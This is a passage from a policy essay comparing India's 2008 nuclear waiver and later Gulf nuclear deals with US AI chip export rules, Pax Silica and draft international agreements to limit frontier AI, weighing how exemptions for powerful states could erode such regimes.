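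Both countries had other reasons to want closer ties with India, including China. But without the waiver, the suppliers' rule would have stood in their way, and Gillard cited the change as a reason to act. This is erosion in the strict sense, because two governments stopped enforcing a condition they had upheld. It has stayed narrow, since neither government has offered the same terms to Pakistan or Israel.

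### The Emirati clause and the Saudi agreement

In 2009, the year after the waiver, the United States demanded much more of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a much smaller customer. The UAE agreed not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel on its territory, and to bring an Additional Protocol into force. American officials came to call these terms the "gold standard". The Emiratis wanted assurance that their neighbours would not get better terms, and got it in a minute attached to the agreement.

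The minute says that the UAE's terms shall be "no less favorable in scope and effect" than those the United States gives any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East in a nuclear cooperation agreement. If one of those states gets better terms, the UAE may ask for the details and then for talks on amending its own agreement to match, but Washington could refuse the amendment. India is outside the region, so its terms never triggered the clause.

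The American and Saudi energy ministers signed a nuclear cooperation agreement on 20 and 22 July 2026, and the Trump administration sent it to Congress on 24 August. It would last 30 years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Talks had lasted more than a decade because Saudi Arabia would not adopt the Additional Protocol or give up enrichment. The Trump administration dropped both conditions.

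Saudi Arabia would accept a bilateral safeguards agreement instead of the protocol, and the IAEA would carry it out. Inspectors could visit at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they were already on site. But these extra powers would apply only where the two countries work together, whereas the protocol would also give inspectors access to the rest of the country.

The agreement permits enrichment up to 20 per cent, subject to a two-year study of whether it makes commercial sense. Davenport (2026) explains in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* that if the study favours enrichment, the United States could build and run the plant itself to keep the technology out of Saudi hands. If the study doesn't favour it, Saudi Arabia would reportedly be free after ten years to enrich alone or with another partner. Chris Wright, the American energy secretary, told Exchange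 Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor* that it was "just not true" that the agreement granted enrichment. His denial is partly fair because the study comes first, but the agreement leaves open an option that the UAE gave up altogether.

The United States has never supplied enrichment technology under an agreement of this kind. Supplying it without the protocol would also conflict with the suppliers' 2011 rule. The Arms Control Association notes that the assessment sent to Congress doesn't discuss the conflict.

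In early October 2026 the agreement was not yet in force. Congress had 90 days of session to block it, and Trump had said that it depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. Scott Roecker of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, told CNN (2026) that nothing obliges the administration to complete the deal after Congress's review.

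The Arms Control Association gives India, Argentina and Brazil as the three precedents for an American nuclear cooperation agreement without the Additional Protocol. That doesn't show that the Indian case led to the Saudi terms. The administration wanted to secure work for American companies, and Saudi Arabia could turn to other suppliers. Washington also resisted the Saudi demands for most of the period since 2008, which would be odd if India's waiver had made them hard to refuse.

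### How much the waiver caused

The waiver's effect is hard to measure because there is little to show how the nuclear regime would have developed if it had refused India. Every government learned of the decision at about the same time, so there is no unaffected group of states to use as a comparison. Washington also chose India partly for its restraint on exports and its growing power. Those qualities would have shaped India's conduct without a waiver, so its good behaviour afterwards is weak evidence of what the waiver achieved.

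Larger shocks have followed the 2008 exception for India. The Fukushima accident in 2011 reduced demand for reactors worldwide. Russia invaded Ukraine, which had given up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil in return for assurances that Russia had signed. The United States left the Iran agreement and later joined Israel in bombing Iranian facilities that had been under inspection. In February 2026 the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces expired. A government that now doubts the value of its NPT promises has more pressing reasons to do so than India's access to nuclear fuel.

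We can most safely attribute an action to the waiver if it required the waiver or if a government cited the waiver to explain it. The uranium sales and the Australian and Japanese policy changes meet this standard, and the inspections at eight more reactors were part of what India gave in return for the waiver. Pakistan's obstruction in Geneva partly meets the standard. There is no good basis for saying that the waiver caused the growth in India's arsenal, the slower spread of the Additional Protocol, Iran's conduct or the Saudi terms.

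In the break-even condition, *d* was the share of their obligations that members drop in response to an exception. The record suggests that *d* is close to zero for obligations members had already accepted, since no member has cited India and then expelled inspectors or left the treaty. Reluctance to take on new obligations is harder to detect. Perkovich's unnamed state, which put off its Additional Protocol after the 2005 announcement, may well be among the 144 states that have one today. If so, the total doesn't reflect the years when inspectors had less access there.

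The Emirati clause could provide clearer evidence than the Indian case has, because it specifies in advance which government may object, whose terms that government may compare with its own, and what it may ask for. If the Saudi agreement enters into force and the UAE then asks for permission to enrich uranium, the request will have a documented cause.

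## Special treatment in AI controls and draft AI agreements

American export law is the closest thing AI has to the nuclear suppliers' rules. Companies train the most capable AI models on thousands of specialised chips. American firms, chiefly Nvidia, design most of those chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the processors. Washington can therefore grant or refuse access to them, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group can with reactors. Unlike the group, it needs nobody's consent to favour a country or to stop favouring it.

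### The country tiers of January 2025

The United States has restricted chip sales to China since October 2022, and in 2023 it extended the licence requirement to several other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains in a footnote that the list covered three groups of countries that American law treats as risky, except those it also places in one of two groups of closer partners. The requirement therefore applied to Pakistan but not to India or Israel.

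On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department announced a much broader system in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025). It covered advanced chips and the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of some closed AI models. Sales anywhere in the world would need a licence unless an exemption applied, and the exemptions depended on which of three tiers a country was in.

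According to Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the United States and 18 allies and partners were in the first tier and could buy chips without restriction. The 18 were Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten members of the European Union. The other 17 EU members were in the second tier, along with about 100 other countries, including India, Israel, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. China was in the third tier with other states under an American arms embargo.

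This was a demotion for India and Israel, which had not needed a licence under the 2023 list. It also gave them the same status as Pakistan, since none of the three counted as a close enough ally to receive chips without restrictions.

The rule's first tier listed the exempt countries by name. Clifford Chance describes them as having strong protection for technology and security interests aligned with America's, which explains why Washington chose them but not how another country could qualify. Companies had a clearer route because their exception was based on criteria. A data centre operator could apply for approved status by meeting security requirements.

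Exporters did not have to comply until mid-May 2025, 120 days after publication. That month the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions protests from the industry and from American partners and allies. The tiers stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for another 18 months.

### Approvals one country at a time

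The administration was reportedly considering separate deals with each country that could make chips part of a trade agreement. NBC Los Angeles' *Trump administration's next wave of China AI chip export rules* quotes analyst Stacy Rasgon's warning that signing many such agreements would take "enormous amounts of time" and could be worse than the tiers. The same week, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang was in Saudi Arabia to announce a sale of the company's Blackwell chips.

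The Gulf governments wanted large numbers of chips, and in November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales to two companies they back, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips if it met American security and reporting requirements, which were meant to keep the chips from reaching China. The requirements applied to the companies, and neither government had to accept limits on the AI it might develop.

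China's terms changed within weeks. In November 2025 the White House blocked the B30A, a weakened Blackwell chip that Nvidia had designed for Chinese buyers. The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia’s downsized AI chip* cites an estimate by a Washington think tank that the B30A would be more than twice as powerful as the best chip from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, an older but still powerful chip. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* lists what Washington asked for in return:

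- The American government would review the customers, and only selected ones could buy.
- Each chip would pass through the United States for inspection on its way from Taiwan to China.
- The United States would collect a 25 per cent duty at that point.

None of these terms limited what Chinese companies could train on the chips, although Tom's Hardware considers the H200 fully capable of training large modern models. US officials were mainly concerned about China's own chip industry. They had apparently concluded that a complete ban was pushing Chinese firms to develop substitutes, and that selling them a chip one generation behind the best would slow that development. Supporters of the Indian nuclear deal had reasoned similarly, but that deal at least included inspections and export promises.

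China's regulators responded to the offer by asking Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they needed and why, and considered allowing imports only to firms that also bought Chinese chips. India, by contrast, badly needed foreign uranium in 2008. A state that can make its own version of what it is being offered, even an inferior one, has less reason to make concessions in return.

### The rule of November 2026

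The Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the tiers with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally rescinded the January 2025 rule and restored the older country groups. About 40 countries had needed licences before, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The bureau added Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to that list because it considered them more likely than most to let chips reach China.

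The main new control concerns computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026), these companies had been training models in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, on chips they could not legally import. An exporter now needs a licence for any data centre it knows will supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed state. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which count for 15,824 units each.

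Companies with an American parent are exempt from the licence requirement for the five added countries if the exporter reports the sale. An American firm can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. The bureau also warned that it would look for countries that tolerate evasion and might restrict their exports to the United States or downgrade their status.

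Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes special terms for two other countries. Chips bound for the UAE need a licence unless every party to the sale has advance approval. Israel's chip designers cannot qualify as "authorized" under the new rule, so factories abroad may need an American licence before handing over chips made for them, unless a separate approval is already in place.

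### Pax Silica

Some of the same countries belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group on the AI supply chain, from mining minerals to making chips and building data centres. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, convened its first summit in Washington on 12 December 2025. India joined on 20 February 2026, during the AI summit in Delhi. Roy (2026), in *India joins U.S. ‘Pax Silica’ semiconductor alliance easing tariff and energy tensions*, links the move to an easing of disputes between India and the United States.

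Republic World (2026) lists eleven members at that point. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States signed first, followed by Greece, Qatar, the UAE and then India. The group aims to bring together "trusted" nations but does not appear to have published criteria for trust. Republic World presents it as a way to keep technology with democratic partners and away from non-aligned or adversarial states. That does not describe the membership well, because Qatar and the UAE are monarchies and India helped found the Non-Aligned Movement.

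Pax Silica selects its members politically, which made it easy to admit India, and India joined ten weeks after the first summit. China, which has blocked India from joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group, is not a member of Pax Silica.

Members don't seem to get easier access to chips in return. Singapore was one of the first signatories, but Washington put it on the list of countries with a high risk of diversion nine months after India joined. The table shows how the three nuclear holdouts, the two Gulf states and China have fared under each arrangement.

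| Country | Licence list from 2023 | January 2025 tier (never enforced) | Pax Silica, February 2026 | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Not on it | Second | Member | Not among the five added countries |
| Israel | Not on it | Second | Member | Chip designers cannot become "authorized" |
| Pakistan | On it | Second | Not a member | Older licence requirement restored |
| Saudi Arabia | On it | Second | Not a member | Older licence requirement restored |
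| UAE | On it | Second | Member | Licence needed unless all parties have advance approval |
| China | On it | Third | Not a member | Licence needed, with new limits on renting chips abroad |

These arrangements are a limited guide to an international regime because buyers of American chips have to meet US conditions, while the United States accepts no matching duty. No other government gave up anything to create the rule, so a special deal for the UAE does not devalue a promise made by another country, such as Canada. But the arrangements show that the United States will trade access to chips for money, investment and help against China, and that it can change the terms within a month.

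### What Washington and Beijing will accept

The United States currently opposes international rules for AI. At the Delhi summit in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, told other governments that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump also opposed global regulation that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

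China is more supportive of international institutions, at least in public. In July 2025 it proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, and in Shenzhen President Xi Jinping urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control. Xi's appeal did not commit China to letting foreign inspectors into its data centres, which would be much harder than supporting coordination. China is also behind in AI, so it would benefit from a rule that slowed the leader.

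Trump made that point after Xi's visit to Washington in September. "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot," he told reporters, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

The two governments nevertheless agreed at the September summit to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue that would meet by November. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump dislikes the word "artificial" (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*), but its own statement kept the usual term.

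Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that on 10 November the Treasury Secretary said the United States and China expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also warned that the countries should have no illusions about their differences. A week later the incident channel was still not working and officials were relying on direct contacts instead, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to China as Trump Meets Xi*.

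Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). He also said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China. So far, neither government has accepted an AI obligation that the other could inspect or enforce.

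Unlike in the nuclear case, the states most likely to stay outside an AI agreement are also its likeliest founders. India, Israel and Pakistan had little part in designing the rules they stayed outside, and the NPT could work without them because the United States and the Soviet Union had both wanted it. In AI, the United States and China are best placed to refuse common terms, but other states would have little reason to join a regime without them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. As founders, the two states could write their special treatment into the agreement.

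### A draft that denies chips to outsiders

Scher and his three co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that believes superintelligence, or AI that far exceeds human abilities, would probably kill everyone if built with present methods. Their draft agreement, dated November 2025, would halt progress towards superintelligence until developers can build it safely. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

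The draft rests on three limits, which would apply to every party:

1. Nobody may train a new model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations.
2. Training runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations need prior approval and monitoring.
3. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility open to inspectors.

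States outside the agreement would lose access to potentially dangerous AI chips, which Article I allows only parties to own or operate. Under Article VI, parties would normally approve chip sales to one another and normally refuse them to anyone else. Chipmaking equipment would be harder to obtain, even for parties, because a state could join, build a chip industry and then leave.

The paper mentions India, Pakistan and Israel once, in a footnote. It credits the NPT with limiting the number of nuclear-armed states, but notes that these three non-signatories, and North Korea after it left, acquired the bomb anyway. It treats a single superintelligence built by a non-signatory as comparable in danger to a full-scale nuclear war. If this is right, tolerating holdouts from an AI agreement, as governments tolerated the nuclear holdouts, would be far too risky.

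In a separate post, the MIRI Technical Governance Team says the coalition would offer outsiders supervised computing power for useful applications, and richer members would help poorer ones with the costs of joining. States that stayed out could face import bans on their AI services and restrictions on raw materials. Any state that moved towards superintelligence, whether a party or not, would face "protective actions" that begin with sanctions and could end with the seizure or destruction of its hardware. A party that wanted to leave would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large clusters, whereas the NPT requires only three months' notice.

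The draft is less strict about rented computing power. Non-parties could use chips in member countries over the internet, under the same monitoring as everyone else. Scher and colleagues add that members could withdraw this access too. But as written, the draft would let a state stay outside, avoid inspection at home and still get some of the benefits of membership.

Taiwan needs special arrangements because it makes most of the world's AI chips but most states do not recognise it as a country. The authors suggest an AI arrangement similar to the one Taiwan has for nuclear technology. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States. A similar arrangement for AI would be nearly the reverse of India's exception, since Taiwan would take on a member's duties without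 membership.

### What the founders would keep

The United States and China would be the first members of the agreement's Executive Council, which could later expand. The council would set policy and appoint the head of the technical body, and the United States and China could each veto the technical body's decisions. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to give written approval for every training run in the monitored range, so either government could stop a project in another country, such as France or Brazil.

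The paper says that the council emulates the NPT's "Board of Governors", meaning the IAEA's board. No member of that board has a veto, so the permanent members of the UN Security Council are a closer comparison.

The vetoes could also weaken inspections. The council approves challenge inspections, which parties use to check a suspicious site at short notice, and it needs consensus to act. Read on its own, Article III would let the United States or China block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by protecting each country's independent intelligence gathering. Article VII also lets parties give foreign inspectors less physical access to facilities that are sensitive for national security. Any party could use that clause, but the great military powers would have the most facilities covered by it.

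Even so, the draft's main prohibition applies to its founders, unlike the NPT's, which exempts the five nuclear-weapon states. The United States and China would have to stop training the kind of models in which they lead. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in 2025, took about three times the permitted number of operations.

The draft agreement's treatment of existing models loosely resembles the NPT's 1967 cutoff date. Parties could keep using models trained before the agreement but could modify them only slightly. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were above the limit. Countries with the best existing models would keep that advantage, except where developers had published the weights for anyone to use.

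The draft also leaves room to bargain with other powers. Scher and colleagues expect the permanent members of the Security Council, and other states with large economies or armed forces, to join only if it serves their interests. They leave the remaining seats on the agreement's council to negotiation. A reluctant power could therefore ask for a seat, and the veto that comes with it, as a condition of joining.

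The post on non-parties relies on the fact that most countries with many chips depend on trade with the United States, China or both. That dependence gives these two founders considerable leverage over everyone else without giving anyone comparable leverage over them. A coalition that excluded both founders could use few of the listed penalties against either one.

### Certifying states instead

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposed a less drastic model. An international organisation would certify whether each state's regulation of AI met common standards, much as existing bodies audit national aviation authorities. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell those states specialised hardware.

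Formally, this is a criteria-based system, since any state could qualify by regulating its companies properly. Its largest exemption is for military AI. The proposal covers only civilian AI, as its title indicates, so every government could exclude its military projects from audits. The exemption would apply equally to all states, but Luxembourg would gain almost nothing from it, while the United States and China could each exclude some of their most powerful systems.

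## Would exemptions erode an AI regime?

According to the erosion argument, a favoured state contributes less than others, other governments notice and contribute less themselves, and the regime loses more than it gains. Each step works differently for AI. The United States and China, as likely founders, would belong to the agreement but be free of some of its rules. "Exemption" therefore describes their position better than "exception".

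### What members would give up

If the common terms limit how large a model anyone may train, most governments would be promising not to do something that nobody in their country can do anyway. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones and that any state outside an agreement between China and the NATO countries would be much less capable. Chatham House, a London research institute, observes that many poorer countries care more about getting access to AI than about regulating it. Such a government might not mind an exemption for the United States if it got computing power in return for joining.

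The NPT had a similar advantage, since nuclear weapons are of little use to most of its members, as Robichaud points out in Asterisk. But AI, unlike nuclear weapons, earns money. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects companies in states outside an agreement to undercut companies inside it, which would then lobby their own governments against joining. Companies in an exempted state could undercut them too, and their advantage would grow as their systems improved. So most members would give up little more than the exempted state at first, but the gap would widen later. For a rich country with its own AI companies, the gap would matter from the start.

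### What members could see

The Soviet Union long objected to on-site inspections, but the superpowers could still limit their missiles in the early 1970s because they could check compliance using satellites and other intelligence (*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, 2025). Computing is harder to watch from outside. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that a state cannot reliably learn the details of what another state is computing without its cooperation (*Verification for International AI Governance*, 2025).

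Outsiders don't know where most frontier AI chips are. Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings that house only 15 per cent of the total (Koopmanschap and Barten, *How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). Epoch looked only for large sites and used public information, so intelligence agencies could find more. Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Research is harder still to detect because it needs relatively few chips, and chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint, according to a comparison with earlier arms control in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026).

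Other members would therefore know that a state was exempt without knowing what it did under the exemption. India's test moratorium is voluntary, but other states can tell that India has kept it. An exempted AI developer could be just as restrained and get no credit for it. Scher and colleagues expect that if chip monitoring were voluntary, the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding some chips. An exemption would give them more reason to suspect this.

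### How members might respond

An AI regime could also erode faster than the NPT. A government that loses faith in the NPT needs years to build a bomb, which gives its neighbours time to change its mind. Finke reports that the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest plan for a much larger gigawatt site allows 12 months. A member that already had the chips and buildings could resume large training runs even sooner.

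Few members could respond in this way. More of them could enforce the rules less strictly, and the effect would depend heavily on which ones did. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that, besides TSMC, the supply chain has other narrow points: the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest features of advanced processors, and three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory. If the Dutch or South Korean government became careless about exports because a rival had won easier terms, the damage would be far greater than if twenty governments without chip industries did the same. The concentration also helps the regime, because a handful of committed suppliers could keep it going even if others complained, and as a last resort could stop making the chips.

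An exemption could also weaken the rule without changing any other government's behaviour. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year as methods improve, which is why their draft restricts research as well as training. Suppose an exempted state continued its research at that pace and its methods spread. A model that now takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, the most their draft allows, would take about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> five years later, which is below the 10<sup>22</sup> at which the draft starts to require approval. The limits would no longer work, even if every other member had kept its promises. India's exception had no such effect, because nothing Indian scientists learned after 2008 made it easier for other countries to build a bomb with few resources.

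### One system could be enough

The argument so far concerns how other members react to an exemption, which the break-even condition measures as *d*, the share of their obligations that they drop. The most important difference between the nuclear and AI cases is that one exempted state might be able to cause the harm that an AI regime exists to prevent. If so, the regime could fail even if every other member complied fully (*d* = 0).

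The NPT has survived even though nine states have nuclear weapons and four of them are now outside the treaty. One reason is that each member's promise keeps most of its value when another state breaks or rejects the rule. Argentina is safer because Brazil has no bomb, whether or not Pakistan has one. Nuclear weapons also do nothing until a government decides to use them, and other governments can deter it from doing so. Scher and colleagues fear an AI system that its own developers cannot control, so deterring the developers would not help. They conclude that a breakout "by anyone, anywhere" must not happen even once.

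How much an exemption weakens an agreement depends on how dangerous one believes the AI systems to be. As an illustration, if three states each have an independent 2 per cent chance per year of causing a global catastrophe, the combined risk over ten years is 45 per cent. An agreement that stops two of them completely and exempts the third lowers the risk to 18 per cent, which is still terrible but much better than no agreement. If the yearly chance is instead 20 per cent, a catastrophe is almost certain without an agreement, and the risk is still 89 per cent with one exemption. The two states that stopped would then have given up their most valuable technology for little reduction in risk.

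So a single exemption makes an AI regime worthless only if an unrestrained developer is very likely to cause the catastrophe. MIRI's researchers believe that is very likely, but Scher and colleagues also report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent. If the risk is closer to that figure, a regime that covers only some states is still worth having. Even then, members seem unlikely to accept heavy burdens for long while the largest remaining danger comes from a state that has accepted none.

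An exempted developer might be more careful if it had no competitors. Finke describes companies that want, or say they want, to slow down but expect their competitors to overtake them. A state whose rivals had all stopped would not have that excuse. But its rivals would have to trust it with an enormous advantage. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that a lead in AI could reinforce itself until it threatened other states' nuclear deterrents, which would tempt those states to act before that happened. An exemption could therefore lead to war even if the exempted state never lost control of its systems.

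The danger comes mainly from exempting a state that already has a large stock of chips or can make its own. If a state has few chips, the members could decline to supply it.

### Opening the civil data centres

Suppose such a state offers the terms India offered in 2006. It will open its civil data centres to inspectors permanently and keep its military ones closed. In return it may buy advanced chips for the open sites.

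Inspectors could easily separate civil buildings from military ones, and they could record the serial number of every chip, much as the IAEA follows nuclear material from one Indian plant to another. But they couldn't separate the models, because a trained model, unlike a gram of plutonium, can be in a civil data centre and a military one at the same time. Harack and colleagues note that small modifications to a finished model take so little computing power that nobody could fully police them once copies had spread. The state could train a model lawfully under inspection, copy it to a closed site and continue its training there.

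It is easier to stop models from moving the other way, from closed sites into civil data centres. Harack and colleagues suggest that inspected hardware could be restricted to models with a known digital fingerprint, which would block those trained at closed sites. The military could still use them on its own machines.

The line between civil and military may also be the wrong one to draw. Robichaud argues that separating the two is not the main problem in AI, because safety researchers worry just as much about powerful civilian systems that don't do what their makers intended. Under a training limit, the important thing is how much computing power the closed sites contain. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations. If the work divides evenly, 1,600 could reach the draft's upper limit of 10<sup>24</sup> in a week, and 10,000 could do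 it in little more than a day. A military data centre just large enough for satellites to spot reliably could therefore break the agreement's main rule within a week.

The purchased chips would make this easier, just as imported uranium could have freed Indian uranium for bombs. Suppose the state makes 200,000 advanced chips a year, with 150,000 going to civil data centres and 50,000 to the military. If it imports 150,000 chips for the inspected civil sites, it can send all 200,000 of its own to the closed military ones. The military then gets four times as many chips as before, even though every imported chip stays at an inspected site.

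Chip supply could well limit a military AI programme, although uranium supply probably did not limit India's arsenal. The computing power used to train the leading models has doubled roughly every six months for a decade, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). But if a country makes no chips, imports can free little for military use except its existing stock. The objection is therefore much stronger against selling chips to China on these terms than against selling them to India or the UAE.

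The members could ask for more than they asked of India. If they tracked every chip from the factory, they would know roughly how many had gone to closed sites, and they could make sales conditional on a ceiling on that number. India never had to accept a ceiling on its bomb material. A ceiling would still leave two gaps. First, any ceiling high enough to interest a modern military would probably also allow a forbidden training run. Second, Aarne and Petrie point out that a state might let chips "go missing" from civil sites and then use them in secret. Inspectors could not search for the missing chips in the closed sites, the obvious place to look first.

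A better solution would be to make the military exemption unnecessary. Harack and colleagues describe systems that would let armed forces prove they were following rules on computing without revealing anything else, even where their computers are. They think inspectors can't verify such rules today but probably could after five years of serious effort. That is a reason to let an exemption for military sites expire.

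### Six ways to write an exemption

The table sets out the main options. Nuclear diplomacy has tried most of them in some form, though seldom for the whole regime.

| Form | Nuclear precedent | Likely effect on other AI members |
|---|---|---|
| No exemption | The suppliers' policy towards all three holdouts from 1992 to 2008, apart from its general exceptions | Equal terms, but a leading power may refuse to join |
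| Named and permanent | India's 2008 waiver | They cannot earn the same terms and can hardly revoke the exemption |
| Criteria-based | The 2011 rule on enrichment and reprocessing exports; the Grossi draft on membership, never adopted | They can try to qualify, and so can states that nobody meant to include |
| Time-limited, with renewal by vote | No international one for a holdout; the American waivers for Pakistan are the closest | They regain some leverage before each vote, unless renewal becomes routine |
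| Automatic ending on a stated breach | No international one; American law cuts off exports after a nuclear test, though the president can waive this | It reassures them if they can detect the breach |
| Benefits without a vote | India's access to trade without membership of the suppliers' group | The favoured state cannot block new rules or new members |

*Signed but Not Sealed*, by Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, found no statistically significant link across 128 arms control agreements between how intrusive an agreement's inspections were and how many signatories failed to ratify it. If anything, agreements with more inspection had slightly fewer such failures. This is mildly encouraging for a regime without exemptions, because diplomats often assume that strict terms will drive states away and that they need exemptions to keep the difficult ones. But the study counts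 only states that signed. India, Israel and Pakistan never signed the NPT, so they aren't counted among the treaty's failures to ratify. The researchers also note that companies, unlike armies, can move to countries with laxer rules.

A permanent exemption is riskier for AI than for nuclear weapons because AI changes so quickly. The governments that exempted India in 2008 knew what a nuclear weapon was and roughly how many India could make, but governments granting a permanent AI exemption could not describe all the systems it would cover. Criteria based on chips or computing operations would also become outdated quickly. If a state qualified by owning a certain amount of computing power, other states would have a reason to build that much before the rule took effect. The NPT avoided this problem by using a cutoff date that had already passed.

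A time limit would shift the burden of persuasion from an exemption's opponents to its supporters. India's waiver continues until every supplier agrees to end it, whereas a five-year exemption would end unless the members agreed to renew it. This would matter even in a regime run by the exempted state. For example, Scher and colleagues' draft gives the United States and China vetoes, but neither could use its veto to prolong an exemption that had expired.

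Congress extended Pakistan's main waiver six times, which shows how easily renewal becomes a habit. Finke, who recommends a five-year term with a possible two-year extension for an AI agreement as a whole, also points out that developers who expect a limit to lapse can spend the final months preparing for its end. Conversely, an exempted state could stockpile chips before a renewal vote it expected to lose. Five years is also a long term compared with the leader's current lead of only seven months.

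An exemption can end automatically only if everyone can see the breach. Seismographs would detect an Indian nuclear test, but no instrument outside a closed data centre would detect a forbidden training run. Even after a proven breach, stopping chip sales would have less effect than stopping uranium sales, because reactors need new fuel regularly, while chips already delivered keep working for years.

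Special hardware might solve part of this problem. Aarne and Petrie discuss chips that would have a tamper-resistant guard processor and stop working unless their licence was regularly renewed. Nuclear suppliers have never been able to switch off a reactor they had sold. However, the technology is still a proposal, and a great power would have to let its rivals have the ability to shut down its computers.

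Offering benefits without a vote would work best for states that want access more than influence. The remote access that Scher and colleagues would allow non-parties is one example, since the coalition could cut it off at once. Such access wouldn't tempt the United States or China, which have plenty of data centres of their own.

Members who came to regret an exemption, whatever its form, might struggle to leave the agreement lawfully. Finke cites the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lets a state withdraw over a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee it. A government that had signed an agreement knowing that it exempted China could hardly call Chinese progress unforeseen, so it would need a withdrawal clause. Finke suggests four months' notice, about as long as a rival might need to build a new data centre.

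### An illustration with numbers

The following example uses invented figures to apply the break-even condition to a permanent exemption and a time-limited one. The members hold 50 per cent of the world's advanced computing power, a powerful state that wants an exemption holds 30 per cent, and others hold the remaining 20 per cent. Without an exemption, the powerful state would stay out of the regime and accept no obligations.

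With an exemption, the state opens data centres containing 60 per cent of its computing power for the first five years. The other members weaken their own obligations by 20 per cent in response.

If the exemption is permanent, the state puts most of its new chips in closed sites, and the open share falls to 30 per cent for the next five years. The members see this and double their dilution to 40 per cent.

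If the exemption needs renewal after five years, the state has a 60 per cent chance of keeping its sites open and winning the vote, a 20 per cent chance of accepting the full terms, and a 20 per cent chance of leaving. On average, it accepts 56 per cent of the common terms (0.6 × 60 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 0). The members' dilution stays at 20 per cent.

The gains and losses below are percentage points of the world's computing power, averaged over the ten years unless the row gives a period.

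| | Permanent | Time-limited |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in years 1–5 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Gain in years 6–10 | 9.0 | 16.8 |
| Average gain | 13.5 | 17.4 |
| Most dilution the regime can bear | 27% | 35% |
| Average dilution assumed | 30% | 20% |
| Average loss | 15.0 | 10.0 |
| Net result | −1.5 | +7.4 |

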